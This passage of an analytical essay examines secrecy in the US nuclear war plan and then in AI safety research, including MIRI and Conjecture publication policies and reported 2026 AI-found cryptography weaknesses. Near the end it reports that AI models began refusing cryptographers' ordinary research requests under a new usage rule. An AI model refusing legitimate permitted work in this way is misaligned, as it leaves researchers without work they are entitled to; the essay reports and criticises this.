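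Outsiders have been much better at counting weapons than targets. In 2010, the government disclosed that its stockpile had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009. Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the Federation of American Scientists' estimate was off by 87 warheads, or less than 2 percent. Analysts can count submarines, bombers and missile silos, then estimate how many warheads each carries.

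Estimates of the target list vary far more. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014) put it at about 16,000 targets at its peak in 1986, whereas the Los Angeles Times gave some 8,500 for 1991. The list may have shrunk in those five years, or one figure may count installations and the other aim points. Blair, a former missile launch officer, also estimated that 125 American weapons were still assigned to Moscow in 2014, a figure that no public document can confirm or refute.

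### What the government discloses now

Whether the public learns the size of the stockpile depends on who is president. The Obama administration published it every year. The first Trump administration released the figure for 2017 but stopped in 2019 without explanation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size*. The Biden administration resumed publication in 2021, but in 2023 its Defense and Energy departments twice turned down requests for an update, the federation reported in *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*.

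The government then released a figure of 3,748 warheads for September 2023, which The War Zone's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* described as the first disclosure since 2021. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated about 3,700 for February 2026. It is hard to see what security the gaps in publication have provided when outsiders can estimate the number so closely without official help.

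Congress is now entitled to more information about nuclear guidance than Kerrey could get about the plan. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear weapons employment strategy of the United States* (2021) requires the president to send Congress a report at least 60 days before a changed strategy takes effect. Another part of the Code requires the Secretary of Defense to brief the defence committees by 15 March each year on the country's nuclear "strategy, plans, and options". This second provision does not mention targets, so the Pentagon could satisfy it with an overview like the one senators received in June 2000, unless the committees insist on more.

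Some of these reports reach the public. In November 2024 the Pentagon issued an unclassified one, the *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), after President Biden had approved new guidance, which stayed secret. Blair noted that the equivalent statement from 2013 had been top secret only weeks before its release, and doubted that publishing it could ever have done exceptionally grave damage. A more innocent explanation for the classification is that officials may have wanted to keep the policy private only until the president had settled it.

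Almost all of the plan is still classified. In one of the more revealing releases, Strategic Command declassified 26 pages of a 123-page briefing on the 2003 version. The Federation of American Scientists' *White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators* used those pages to show that planners had added options for attacking regional states. Officials had only hinted at this in 2002, when Secretary of State Colin Powell said on television that prudent planners had to consider such countries.

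The policy was changing again in 2026. On 24 August, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported the direction of the Trump administration's new guidance. In September, senators attended a closed briefing on defence strategy. Klippenstein (2026), an independent journalist, then published testimony by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*. Colby wrote that the department was "increasing" the president's nuclear options. Klippenstein complained that neither Congress nor the press had mentioned it.

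## Does secrecy make errors last?

Some of the SIOP's faults lasted about thirty years, and during those years hardly anyone could see the plan. That alone does not show that secrecy was the reason. The services wanted more weapons, presidents had other worries, and large organisations keep bad habits without any help from classification. The case against secrecy is easier to test in numbered steps:

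1. A plan with thousands of interlocking parts contains errors that its authors are badly placed to see.
2. People with other interests and skills can find many of those errors.
3. Secrecy keeps most such people away from the plan.
4. The few who do get in depend on the planners for their information.
5. When only insiders know about an error, they come under little pressure to correct it.

Therefore errors last longer in a secret plan than they would if more people could see it.

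"Error" here covers both miscalculations and destruction beyond what the plan's purpose required. The conclusion is about whether secret errors tend to last longer than public ones, so a few quickly fixed secret errors, or a few public ones that were never fixed, would not refute it.

### Testing the premises

Businesses find many of their mistakes because mistakes cost them money. Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote the classic account of bureaucracy early in the twentieth century, noted that an official who gets a statistic wrong usually suffers no loss from it. War planners had even less to correct them, since nobody could test the plan. In an interview with Stover (2020), *Trump's nuclear insecurities and other secrets from the author of "The Bomb"*, Kaplan said that Franklin Miller asked an officer at SAC headquarters whether SAC could still do its job with fewer weapons. The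 officer replied that they didn't deal with that kind of question. They assigned the weapons they had to the targets on their list. Someone could do that job perfectly for years without noticing that the total made no sense.

Miller also found that Soviet commanders could not have told the smallest "limited" attack in the plan from an all-out one. That attack used 900 missiles. He had an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency work out how many missiles it would take before Soviet radar showed only one big blob, and the answer was 200. The planners knew the first number and the analyst could work out the second, but nobody could see the error until Miller put them together. This is good evidence for the first two premises.

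The critics of 1960 also noticed problems that their own jobs had taught them to look for. Admiral Felt, whose forces were downwind, worried about fallout. According to the National Security Archive, Army officers complained that the points planners gave each target to show its worth were "arbitrary" and that attacks on cities were "wasteful". But the second premise holds for only many errors, not all, because outsiders miss things too. Kistiakowsky recommended putting the plan into effect, and the Defense Atomic Support Agency thought the damage was about right.

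Secrecy kept out most potential critics, but unevenly. Army and Navy officers, who wanted a larger share of the plan, could see it, while members of Congress and most of RAND's analysts, who had no service to promote, could not. Even the engineers responsible for the weapons' safety often lacked facts they needed to improve it, according to Blair's review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. One document that Schlosser obtained listed at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. In 1970 a Pentagon task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded that classifying technical information could easily do "far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion and review".

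The evidence for the fourth premise is even stronger. Weber compared a political leader facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. He thought an absolute monarch was in one way weaker than a constitutional one, because a constitutional monarch heard public criticism, while an absolute monarch learned only what his officials told him. Secretaries of Defense were almost as dependent on officials for what they knew about the SIOP. When McNamara asked what the plan would do to a city like Hiroshima, he got a figure about one-thirtieth of what Rathjens had found in the actual assignments.

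The Joint Chiefs had tried to avoid this dependence. In October 1960 they arranged briefings from their own liaison officers in Omaha, asked the planners for detailed information, and set up a working group to check the plan against their guidance. But the Chiefs and Secretary Gates had only a short time in late November and early December to review the plan themselves. Blair gives a later example of what a briefing can conceal. He says SAC's planners quietly assigned large numbers of weapons to targets in the suburbs of Soviet cities, so a president who chose to spare the cities would have destroyed many of them anyway. An official could discover this only by comparing the aim points with a map.

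The fifth premise is the weakest. General Shoup complained in February 1961 that the plan attacked China whether or not China was fighting, and by August 1962 a president could leave China out. Nobody outside the government had pressed for the change, because nobody outside knew about the problem. Other faults lasted much longer:

| Fault | Who could see it | First raised | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
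| No reliable way to spare China | Commanders and the Joint Chiefs | By February 1961 | August 1962 |
| Excessive damage rules | Commanders, the science adviser, the Secretary | By November 1960 | Early 1990s |
| No allowance for fire | Anyone who read about nuclear weapons | In public in 1950; inside the Navy in October 1960 | Never, while the SIOP lasted |
| Duplicate weapons on single targets | Someone with the whole target list | Mid-1980s | 1991 |

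The omission of fire was the most public fault, yet it outlasted all the others, which suggests that secrecy was not the main reason faults lasted. What the services stood to lose from a correction explains the pattern better. Letting a president spare China took no bombers from SAC, whereas easing the damage rules or counting fire would have made it harder for the services to justify new weapons. Secrecy clearly mattered for duplication, the last row, which built up over decades while no outsider had the list. Officials removed much of it within about six years of Miller's first questions.

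### Why insiders stop listening

Weber thought that officials conceal what they know partly to stay superior to everyone else. He accepted that diplomats and soldiers need secrets, but in the translation that Harper's printed in *Weber* (2009), he called the "official secret" an invention of bureaucracy. He wrote that bureaucrats defend it fanatically, far beyond diplomacy and the military, because they want power, and that they prefer a badly informed parliament.

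Weber's theory fits some of the SIOP's history better than the rest. General Power stopped his staff's war games and had the material destroyed after the Navy ran a test he disliked, which looks very much like an official protecting his position. But the officials who turned away Senator Kerrey in 2000 seem mostly to have been confused about their own rules. The theory is also hard to apply to a war plan because so much of the plan falls under the military secrecy that Weber thought legitimate.

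Weber's ideas later influenced a commission on government secrecy that Congress created under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The commission opened its hearings with an account of those ideas and issued a unanimous report in 1997. It described secrecy as a kind of regulation. The government publishes the ordinary regulations that tell citizens how to behave, but when it uses secrecy to limit what they may know, they cannot find out what the limits are. Moynihan (1997) said in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* that officials had created roughly 400,000 new Top Secret designations in a single year.

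The Moynihan Commission thought that too much secrecy also harmed decisions inside the government, and its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* lists policymakers who are "not fully informed" among the consequences. It also found that officials persistently mixed secrecy that protected the country with secrecy that increased their own power. Moynihan wrote in his 1998 book *Secrecy* that agencies treat secrets as assets and share them only in exchange for other agencies' secrets (quoted in the newsletter of AFIO, an association of former intelligence officers, 1999). Officials who lack the information, he wrote, then make decisions "either ... poorly or not at all".

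The commission proposed a law that would require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosing information before classifying it, and to leave it unclassified if they had significant doubt. The law would not have given anyone authority to withhold information from Congress. Two decades later, Congress had still not passed it.

National Review's *D.C. Confidential* (1998) said Moynihan was "bound to win" the argument. He had an advantage because officials who knew of useful secrets were usually not allowed to cite them in reply. The commission conceded that most recent wartime successes of secrecy were still classified. It also chose not to examine particular secret operations, so its findings support the general argument but don't show how much secrecy harmed a particular war plan.

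Ellsberg also described how secrecy affects the people who hold clearances. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints, from his memoir, what he told Henry Kissinger in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter the government. Ellsberg said Kissinger would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above Top Secret. At first the new information would thrill him. Then he would feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without it, and after about two weeks he would start to think everyone else was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that secret information is often wrong.

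Ellsberg warned Kissinger that he was in danger of becoming "something like a moron", because he would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the same clearances. Whenever such a person gave him advice, Kissinger would wonder whether they would say the same thing if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg said that most people find this question exhausting and eventually stop listening. Kissinger would also have to hide what he knew, so he would think about what he wanted the other person to believe.

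Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself. That makes him a good witness to the experience, but he can't say how common it was. Secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing the plan. If he was right, it also makes insiders discount what outsiders can learn without seeing it, which is damage the five premises leave out.

Moynihan gave the example of a survey of a thousand Cubans that the social scientist Lloyd Free conducted in the spring of 1960. It found that they overwhelmingly supported Fidel Castro. The results were public, and American agencies received them. The following April the United States backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs that was supposed to set off an uprising, but none came. In his *Chairman's Foreword* to the commission's report, Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been classified. That is a guess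 about why officials ignored it, and they may have done so simply because they wanted the invasion too much.

Experiments give this some support. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found that people gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another experiment, they used two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. According to *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, the researchers chose at random which paper to describe to participants as once classified and which as always public. Most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned.

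Because the labels were random, the papers themselves cannot explain the difference. But the researchers measured how people judged documents. They did not compare decisions made by groups working in secret and in the open, which would bear more directly on the SIOP. Officials might also trust secret papers less as they gain experience, as Ellsberg told Kissinger he eventually would.

### Did the critics lack knowledge or power?

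Admirals, generals and the president's science adviser identified the plan's main faults within weeks of its completion, and some of them did so before the Joint Chiefs approved it. This is the best reason to doubt that secrecy made the errors last, since these critics already knew enough about the plan. They lost because General Power controlled the planning, the Joint Chiefs disagreed among themselves, and two presidents chose not to force the issue.

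The timing strengthens this objection. Burke asked "how much is enough" in 1959. In February 1960 he objected to overkill at the meeting where Eisenhower, who was also worried about it, approved the "optimum mix" of targets. After Kistiakowsky's report that autumn, Eisenhower said he wanted "to get this thing right down to the deterrence", but he left office without doing so. Kennedy behaved similarly over the authority Eisenhower had given commanders to launch on their own. By Blair's account, Kennedy's advisers urged him to end it, but he worried about overruling a revered general, so he neither revoked Eisenhower's letters nor signed new ones.

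The best reply is that these men knew the general faults of the plan and almost none of the particular ones. Suppose a reviewer picks 30 of SIOP-62's 1,060 aim points at random. If a fault affects one aim point in ten, the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If it affects only one aim point, the chance is 30 in 1,060, or less than 3 percent. A reviewer can therefore discover in a short visit that a plan is excessive everywhere, but needs the whole list to find the single worst target.

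The difference mattered because Power could answer a general complaint. When told that his assumptions were too cautious, he said that caution was wise in a nuclear war. He could hardly have said that about 69 warheads aimed at one missile-defence site. Kaplan told Stover that the Joint Chiefs readily accepted the 1991 arms treaty because they had watched Miller's work and could see that they did not need all the weapons. In this case detailed knowledge changed what the Chiefs were willing to accept, though the collapse of the Soviet bloc was also changing their minds.

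The critics' objections were also secret. Burke could appeal only to the other Chiefs, the Secretary and the president, and he had nobody else to turn to once they had decided. Historians first read his files in 1981. Until then Congress paid for bombers and missiles without knowing that the head of the Navy thought the plan would kill more people than it needed to. Congress probably would not have acted on his objections in 1961 even if it had known about them. Kennedy had come into office believing the Air Force's estimate that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and a frightened public might have asked for more weapons. By the 1970s voters and legislators might have been more receptive to Burke's objections.

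So the objection refutes the simple version of the argument, that nobody knew, but it is weaker against the version that too few people knew enough.

The Army and Navy had good reasons to find fault with an Air Force plan, and this kind of rivalry can replace some outside review. Weber described rulers who deliberately used one expert to check another. But he also described the Russian tsar's ministries, which fought each other with long memoranda that the tsar could not judge. American presidents had a similar difficulty. General Twining told Eisenhower that the Navy would "sabotage" a trial of the new arrangement. Burke told the Secretary of the Navy that Air Force leaders were using "exactly the same techniques as the Communists". A president who hears his officers talk about each other like this can easily attribute their technical objections to jealousy.

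Rivals also tend to stop objecting when they get a larger share. When Power accepted every change that the Army and Navy proposed to the allocation of weapons, they stopped objecting openly. None of the services had much to gain by arguing that all of them should have fewer weapons, and someone with no weapons of his own would have been freer to argue this.

Planners left fire out of their damage estimates although its physics was public. Lynn Eden attributes the omission to the methods they inherited, an explanation that doesn't depend on secrecy. Secrecy did make the omission harder to challenge, and cleared planners might also have dismissed outside physicists for the reason Ellsberg warned about. But Harold Brode had the planners' attention and government money, and he still failed to get fire included. An error can clearly last for decades without secrecy, so secrecy is at most one cause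 among several.

**Some leaders lost interest in reform or came to agree with the planners.** Soon after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked why the country was buying so many more nuclear weapons, since forty missiles that could destroy forty Soviet cities ought to deter an attack. Then he reasoned that if deterrence failed, he would want to strike Soviet missiles, and that would take more than forty. Nobody had deceived him; he had accepted part of the planners' case through his own reasoning. McNamara later explained that in a crisis he could have "cut back on the strike options", a belief that made further reform less urgent.

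The argument should exclude policies that leaders understood and still wanted, because those were not errors that secrecy preserved. This excludes much of the SIOP's destructiveness, including the basic decision to attack cities as well as military targets. Lack of interest is different, because secrecy helps cause it. A senator who cannot see the war plan has little reason to spend months learning how such plans work. Still, access does not guarantee interest. In 2017, senators held the first hearing in about forty years on the president's power to order a nuclear launch. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told them that Congress could change the arrangement, but according to Kaplan, nobody was willing to try.

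**Errors in open programmes.** Public debate has sometimes produced more weapons. Jimmy Carter loathed the MX missile but accepted it in the hope of getting an arms treaty through the Senate, and Barack Obama agreed to modernise bombers, submarines and land-based missiles in exchange for another treaty, as Kaplan told Stover. Secret programmes can also go well. The Moynihan Commission praised Lockheed's Skunk Works, an aircraft workshop that quickly developed a plane to spy on the Soviet Union and kept it secret.

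Openness at least lets critics learn the consequences of a bad decision and who made it. Carter's opponents and supporters could argue about the MX missile because they knew it existed. This is a reason to expect open programmes to correct themselves sooner, but it isn't evidence that they do. Testing it properly would require a similar war plan that many people could read, and no country has had one. The known examples are also a poor sample, because officials are still hiding both successes and failures.

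### What secrecy protected, and from whom

The Soviet Union could have used much of what was in the plan besides the bombers' routes. A list of aim points would have shown it which bases the Americans had found and which they had missed. Knowing that the plan included an option to strike first might have made a crisis more dangerous. Soviet generals said after the Cold War that they had consistently feared an American first strike, and so had wanted to be able to strike first themselves. Burr points out that reading the SIOP would have done little to reassure them.

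A second reason for secrecy was concern about how allies would react. American bombers flew from foreign airfields, and fallout from SIOP-62 would have drifted over friendly countries. An allied government that learned how much fallout to expect might have asked the bombers to leave. This reason is less comfortable than the first, because the ally would have been objecting to a real danger to its own people. But the concern went beyond embarrassment, because losing the bases would have weakened the United States against an enemy.

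Officials also advise more frankly in private. Burke would probably not have compared the Air Force to the Communists if he had expected to read the remark in a newspaper. Too little privacy can leave historians and auditors with fewer records. Moynihan recalled that in the 1990s officials decided not to object to arms shipments to Bosnia and never wrote the decision down. The Deputy Secretary of State explained that anything on paper was more likely to become public.

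Moynihan's commission argued that the government would protect real secrets better if it kept fewer secrets. Its vice-chairman, Representative Larry Combest, was less sure. In *Protecting National Security Secrets in a "Culture of Openness"* he called protecting and reducing secrecy "divergent at best" and wrote that they conflicted in some respects. He was right in the case of a war plan, because every extra reader makes a leak a little more likely, however few other secrets the government keeps.

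None of this gives planners much reason to keep the plan from their own cleared superiors. Letting the Secretary of Defense and a few of his analysts read it would have added only slightly to the risk from spies, since officers in Omaha and overseas already handled it. The Secretary and the president managed relations with allies, so they had to know what the plan would do to those countries. Only the need for frank advice gives subordinates any claim to privacy from their superiors. Planners may reasonably want to argue over a draft before the Secretary reads it, but that claim ends when they ask him to approve the plan, because it is then no longer advice.

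The satellite photographs come closest to being an exception, but the danger was a reason to limit how many analysts saw them. It was not a reason to keep the results from anyone who had to approve the targets.

### Fifty analysts in 1961

Suppose, after visiting Omaha in February 1961, McNamara had chosen fifty cleared people from outside the Air Force to examine SIOP-62. They would have come from the Army, the Navy, the weapons laboratories and the White House science staff. He would have given them the full target list, the weapon assignments and three months, and they would have reported to him, not to Power.

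Fifty people working sixty days each would have had 3,000 working days, far more than the roughly ten that the members of Kistiakowsky's group spent in Omaha between them. Each person would have had to study about 21 aim points and 65 weapons, which is manageable.

Reviewers would probably have found the planners' mistakes about fallout and losses on the ground, and noticed that some cities would receive many times what the damage rules required. But the review would not necessarily have made the plan smaller, because allowing for losses on the ground raised the number of weapons each target needed.

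Cutting the total number of weapons would have been harder than finding the mistakes. Only McNamara or the Chiefs could have changed the instruction to find a task for every available force, and until they did, planners would have moved any spare weapon to another aim point. McNamara already knew how many weapons the 90 percent rule required, yet he accepted it for nuclear targets in 1962. The analysts would also have reported in about May, just before the Berlin crisis, when a Secretary of Defense would have been reluctant to tell the Chiefs that they had too many weapons.

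Burke's forty naval officers are another reason for doubt. They came from outside the Air Force, and there were almost as many of them as McNamara's fifty. They were already working on the plan in Omaha, and it still came out as it did. But they worked for Power and had to write the plan by a deadline, while McNamara's fifty would have worked for the one man who could reject it and would have had no duty except to find fault. Whom the reviewers answered to would have mattered more than how many there were.

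Giving the fifty access would have risked a leak. If each had a one in a thousand chance of giving the plan away in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent a year. The one in a thousand is invented, but the danger was real, since a panel with civilian consultants might well have included Ellsberg, who later copied his notes on the war plans to release them.

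A single review in 1961 would probably have corrected the fallout estimates, given McNamara better arguments for the next plan, and left the number of weapons about where it was. A standing panel might have done much more. The planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow in the early 1960s, and Miller's colleague counted 689 within his circle around the city nearly thirty years later. If the two counts cover roughly the same area, which they may not, the number grew by about 8 percent a year. A planner revising last year's assignments might hardly notice that growth, but an outsider comparing two plans ten years apart would see that the number had more than doubled and could ask why.

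### A weaker argument

The original conclusion was too broad. Errors could last without secrecy, since the planners left out fire even though everyone knew about it. Insiders could also correct an error in secret, as a handful of them did when they changed the plan for China in about eighteen months. Much of what horrified later readers was policy that informed leaders had approved.

The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that secrecy helps an error last when people can see it only in the full details of a plan, those who hold that information would lose something by correcting the error, and no independent reviewer can look at the details. The duplicated weapons that Miller found fit all three conditions, and the evidence for them is strong. The damage rules fit less well because many critics knew about them. Secrecy kept those critics from finding allies in Congress or among the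 public, but nobody can say how many more years the rules lasted as a result.

Review by a few outsiders with security clearances would have dealt with much of this problem without making any targets public. They would have needed the whole plan, enough time to read it, and a superior willing to act on what they found.

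## Withholding research results in AI safety

An officer who read part of the SIOP knew from its stamp that it was secret, but AI researchers who discover something dangerous usually have no such marking to go by. They must decide for themselves whether to publish, often before anyone else knows the result exists.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards* for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types he describes are especially relevant to AI research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general notion that others can develop for themselves, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when pointing to an already available fact shows an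 attacker where to look.

The definition is so broad that Bostrom's list includes even the risk that a firm loses its intellectual property and the risk of embarrassment. These risks differ in who would be hurt. A leaked trade secret mainly hurts the company that owned it, and an embarrassing fact hurts someone's reputation. A state secret is whatever a government has decided to restrict, whether or not its release would hurt anyone. The results that worry AI safety researchers could hurt people with no connection to the organisation holding them.

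One result can belong to several of these categories. A cheaper way to train powerful models is worth money to the company that finds it, but it might also help a careless rival build something dangerous. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, largely to keep its lead over competitors. Outsiders could not have told from the delay alone whether the motive was commercial or safety. A better sign is whether the company warns people who could reduce the danger, since a company guarding a trade secret has no reason to tell anyone.

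### When any one researcher can publish

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on nuclear fission, because he feared a German bomb. Some agreed, but in April Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris reported in *Nature* that each fission released several neutrons, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Ministry about a possible new explosive.

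Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg later called this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people hold a result and each can publish it alone, the decision is effectively made by the person who thinks it least dangerous, who is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

Suppose publishing a result would do one unit of net harm. Each researcher estimates the effect with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one unit. A single researcher will wrongly think publication beneficial about 16 percent of the time. If five researchers have the result, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 percent. With twenty equally accurate researchers, it is 97 percent.

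The opposite mistake is also possible. If everyone must agree before publication, the person who most overrates the danger decides. The same assumptions, with a benefit of one unit in place of the harm for the last column, give these results for five researchers:

| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful result | Chance of suppressing a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | 0.01% |
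| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and his colleagues recommended that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by voting or imagining what a typical member would conclude. Voting works less well in practice than in the table, because researchers who trained together and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Voting also spreads the secret further, because researchers have to tell one another about the result before they can vote on it.

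### The policies of MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made secrecy its default in November 2018. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

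Soares gave several reasons. Work meant to make AI safer might also show others how to make it more powerful, and researchers could not easily predict which ideas would do so. He thought they would think more freely if they did not have to consider the consequences of publishing each new idea. He also wanted them to spend their time on the problem itself instead of using much of it to explain unfinished work to outsiders.

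In December 2020 MIRI reported that this research had largely failed. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main effort. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since the problem was extremely hard and plenty of published research fails too. But outsiders had no chance to notice early that the approach wouldn't work, and another group could spend years on it without knowing why MIRI gave it up.

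Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on AI safety, published a policy that July for handling sensitive information, mainly discoveries that could speed up the development of powerful AI. The policy sorted information into three levels: secret, for named individuals; private, for selected groups; and public, for everyone. This resembles the military's need-to-know rule on a small scale and has the same weakness, because a colleague who could find a mistake may not be allowed to see the work. But outsiders could read the policy and knew that Conjecture was keeping secrets, which made those secrets shallow in Pozen's terms.

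### The cryptography findings of 2026

A much larger case became public on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a bug in one program will not remove them. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery, and the names of the algorithms.

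They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to those methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Anthropic had published earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. On 30 November the company published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic seems to publish attacks on systems that nobody yet depends on and withhold those that could hurt people now, which is a sensible distinction.

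*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had been talking since the summer with Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google about their progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is consistent with their having found weaknesses, because a weakness can make an attack faster without making it practical.

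The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, added that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had stopped in November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first.

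The agency replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The agency very probably did make the request, since several news organisations reported it from their own sources. It is less certain that every company fully complied, because VandeHei could not establish this and the joint statement did not mention a pause.

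### Should the research itself slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, treated how to disclose a discovery and whether to slow research as separate questions, which the reported pause had not done. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supported careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond, but opposed slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a method after many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

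Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in public confidence in cryptography. Her argument does not depend on that interest, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited it approvingly. But she understates the risk of theft. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. A laboratory that pauses avoids creating an attack that a spy could copy. Whether a pause helps depends on how far ahead the American companies are and how well they guard their computers. If rivals are only a few months behind, a pause gains very little time and leaves defenders less prepared.

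A weakness is also less likely to stay secret the longer it must be kept. Suppose, for illustration, that other groups together have an even chance of finding a given weakness in any one year. The chance that it stays secret is then about 3 percent (0.5⁵) over five years and 67 percent (0.5^(7/12)) over seven months, roughly the time until the companies' own deadline. On these assumptions, moving quickly to safer methods does far more good than guarding the secret for longer. However, many banks, hospitals and governments will take longer to move than the two companies, and a spy who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them years later.

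On 8 December Anthropic went beyond withholding its own results. The new rule in its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* bars customers from using its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems that such cryptography relies on. The company expected its expanded safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus model. It acknowledged that they might also block legitimate work, including designing new cryptography and some number theory.

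That percentage is a poor measure of the harm to research, because cryptographers make up a tiny share of Anthropic's users. A rule could affect almost no sessions and still stop a large part of the field's work. Paul Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, had already heard from colleagues that AI models had begun to refuse their ordinary research requests. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), he warned that big companies would probably negotiate exceptions while small firms and independent researchers could not.

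The rule also covers attacks on the post-quantum replacements. The government is urging everyone to adopt these new methods quickly, while Anthropic stops outsiders from using some of the best available tools to test them. An AI model helped find the weakness in HAWK, which was also a post-quantum scheme.

### What withholding costs

Published attacks vary in how easily others can check them. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explained that anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and checking whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check because it only made an attack somewhat faster. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a result, but human experts still have to decide whether the proof establishes the right statement.

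Nobody outside the companies and the government can do either for the withheld findings. The companies probably have the basic mathematics right, since they have strong reasons to check it and the government took it seriously enough to issue a public warning. Their judgment that the post-quantum standards are safe deserves more outside scrutiny, because it is a claim about what an attack cannot do, and a cryptographer who had seen the attack might find a way to extend it.

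Withholding results can also waste work. The companies found their weaknesses separately, and they did not say in their statement whether they found the same ones. If they did, the second team repeated the first team's work, though it also provided some confirmation. Other researchers may now spend months looking for a weakness that someone has already found, or trying to defend a method that the companies know is failing. Grubbs expects some American cryptographers to leave universities for AI companies and do secret work there, which would leave fewer people outside the companies who can check it.

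People who cannot see a result also find it hard to judge how dangerous it is. A week before the joint statement, the mathematician John Cook considered rumours that the companies were hiding a breakthrough. One piece of evidence was the conspicuous absence of cryptography from the fields in which AI had recently helped to publish proofs. But in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) saw a reason to doubt the rumours, since proving a theorem that everyone already believes does not break a code, and an attack needs a new idea. His reasoning was sound, but the companies did know of weaknesses they had not published.

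Official statements did not settle how serious the danger was. On 2 December three government bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice the same day described the discoveries as "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if an attack is possible but needs years of work or enormous computing power. A bank needs to know how serious the threat is to decide whether to replace its systems this year or in five years.

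By then, information had begun to leak, as Bostrom's attention hazard would suggest. Grubbs wrote that on 7 December The New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of securing websites and digital payments, as an area of concern. That gives anyone planning an attack much less to search through, even though it does not tell them how to carry one out.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

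People who worry about AI have looked to nuclear history for guidance before. In 2015 MIRI published Katja Grace's study of Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret. More recently, Grubbs recounts, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that the government might reserve some dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for its own institutions and national laboratories. Some of those laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they already do similarly restricted work.

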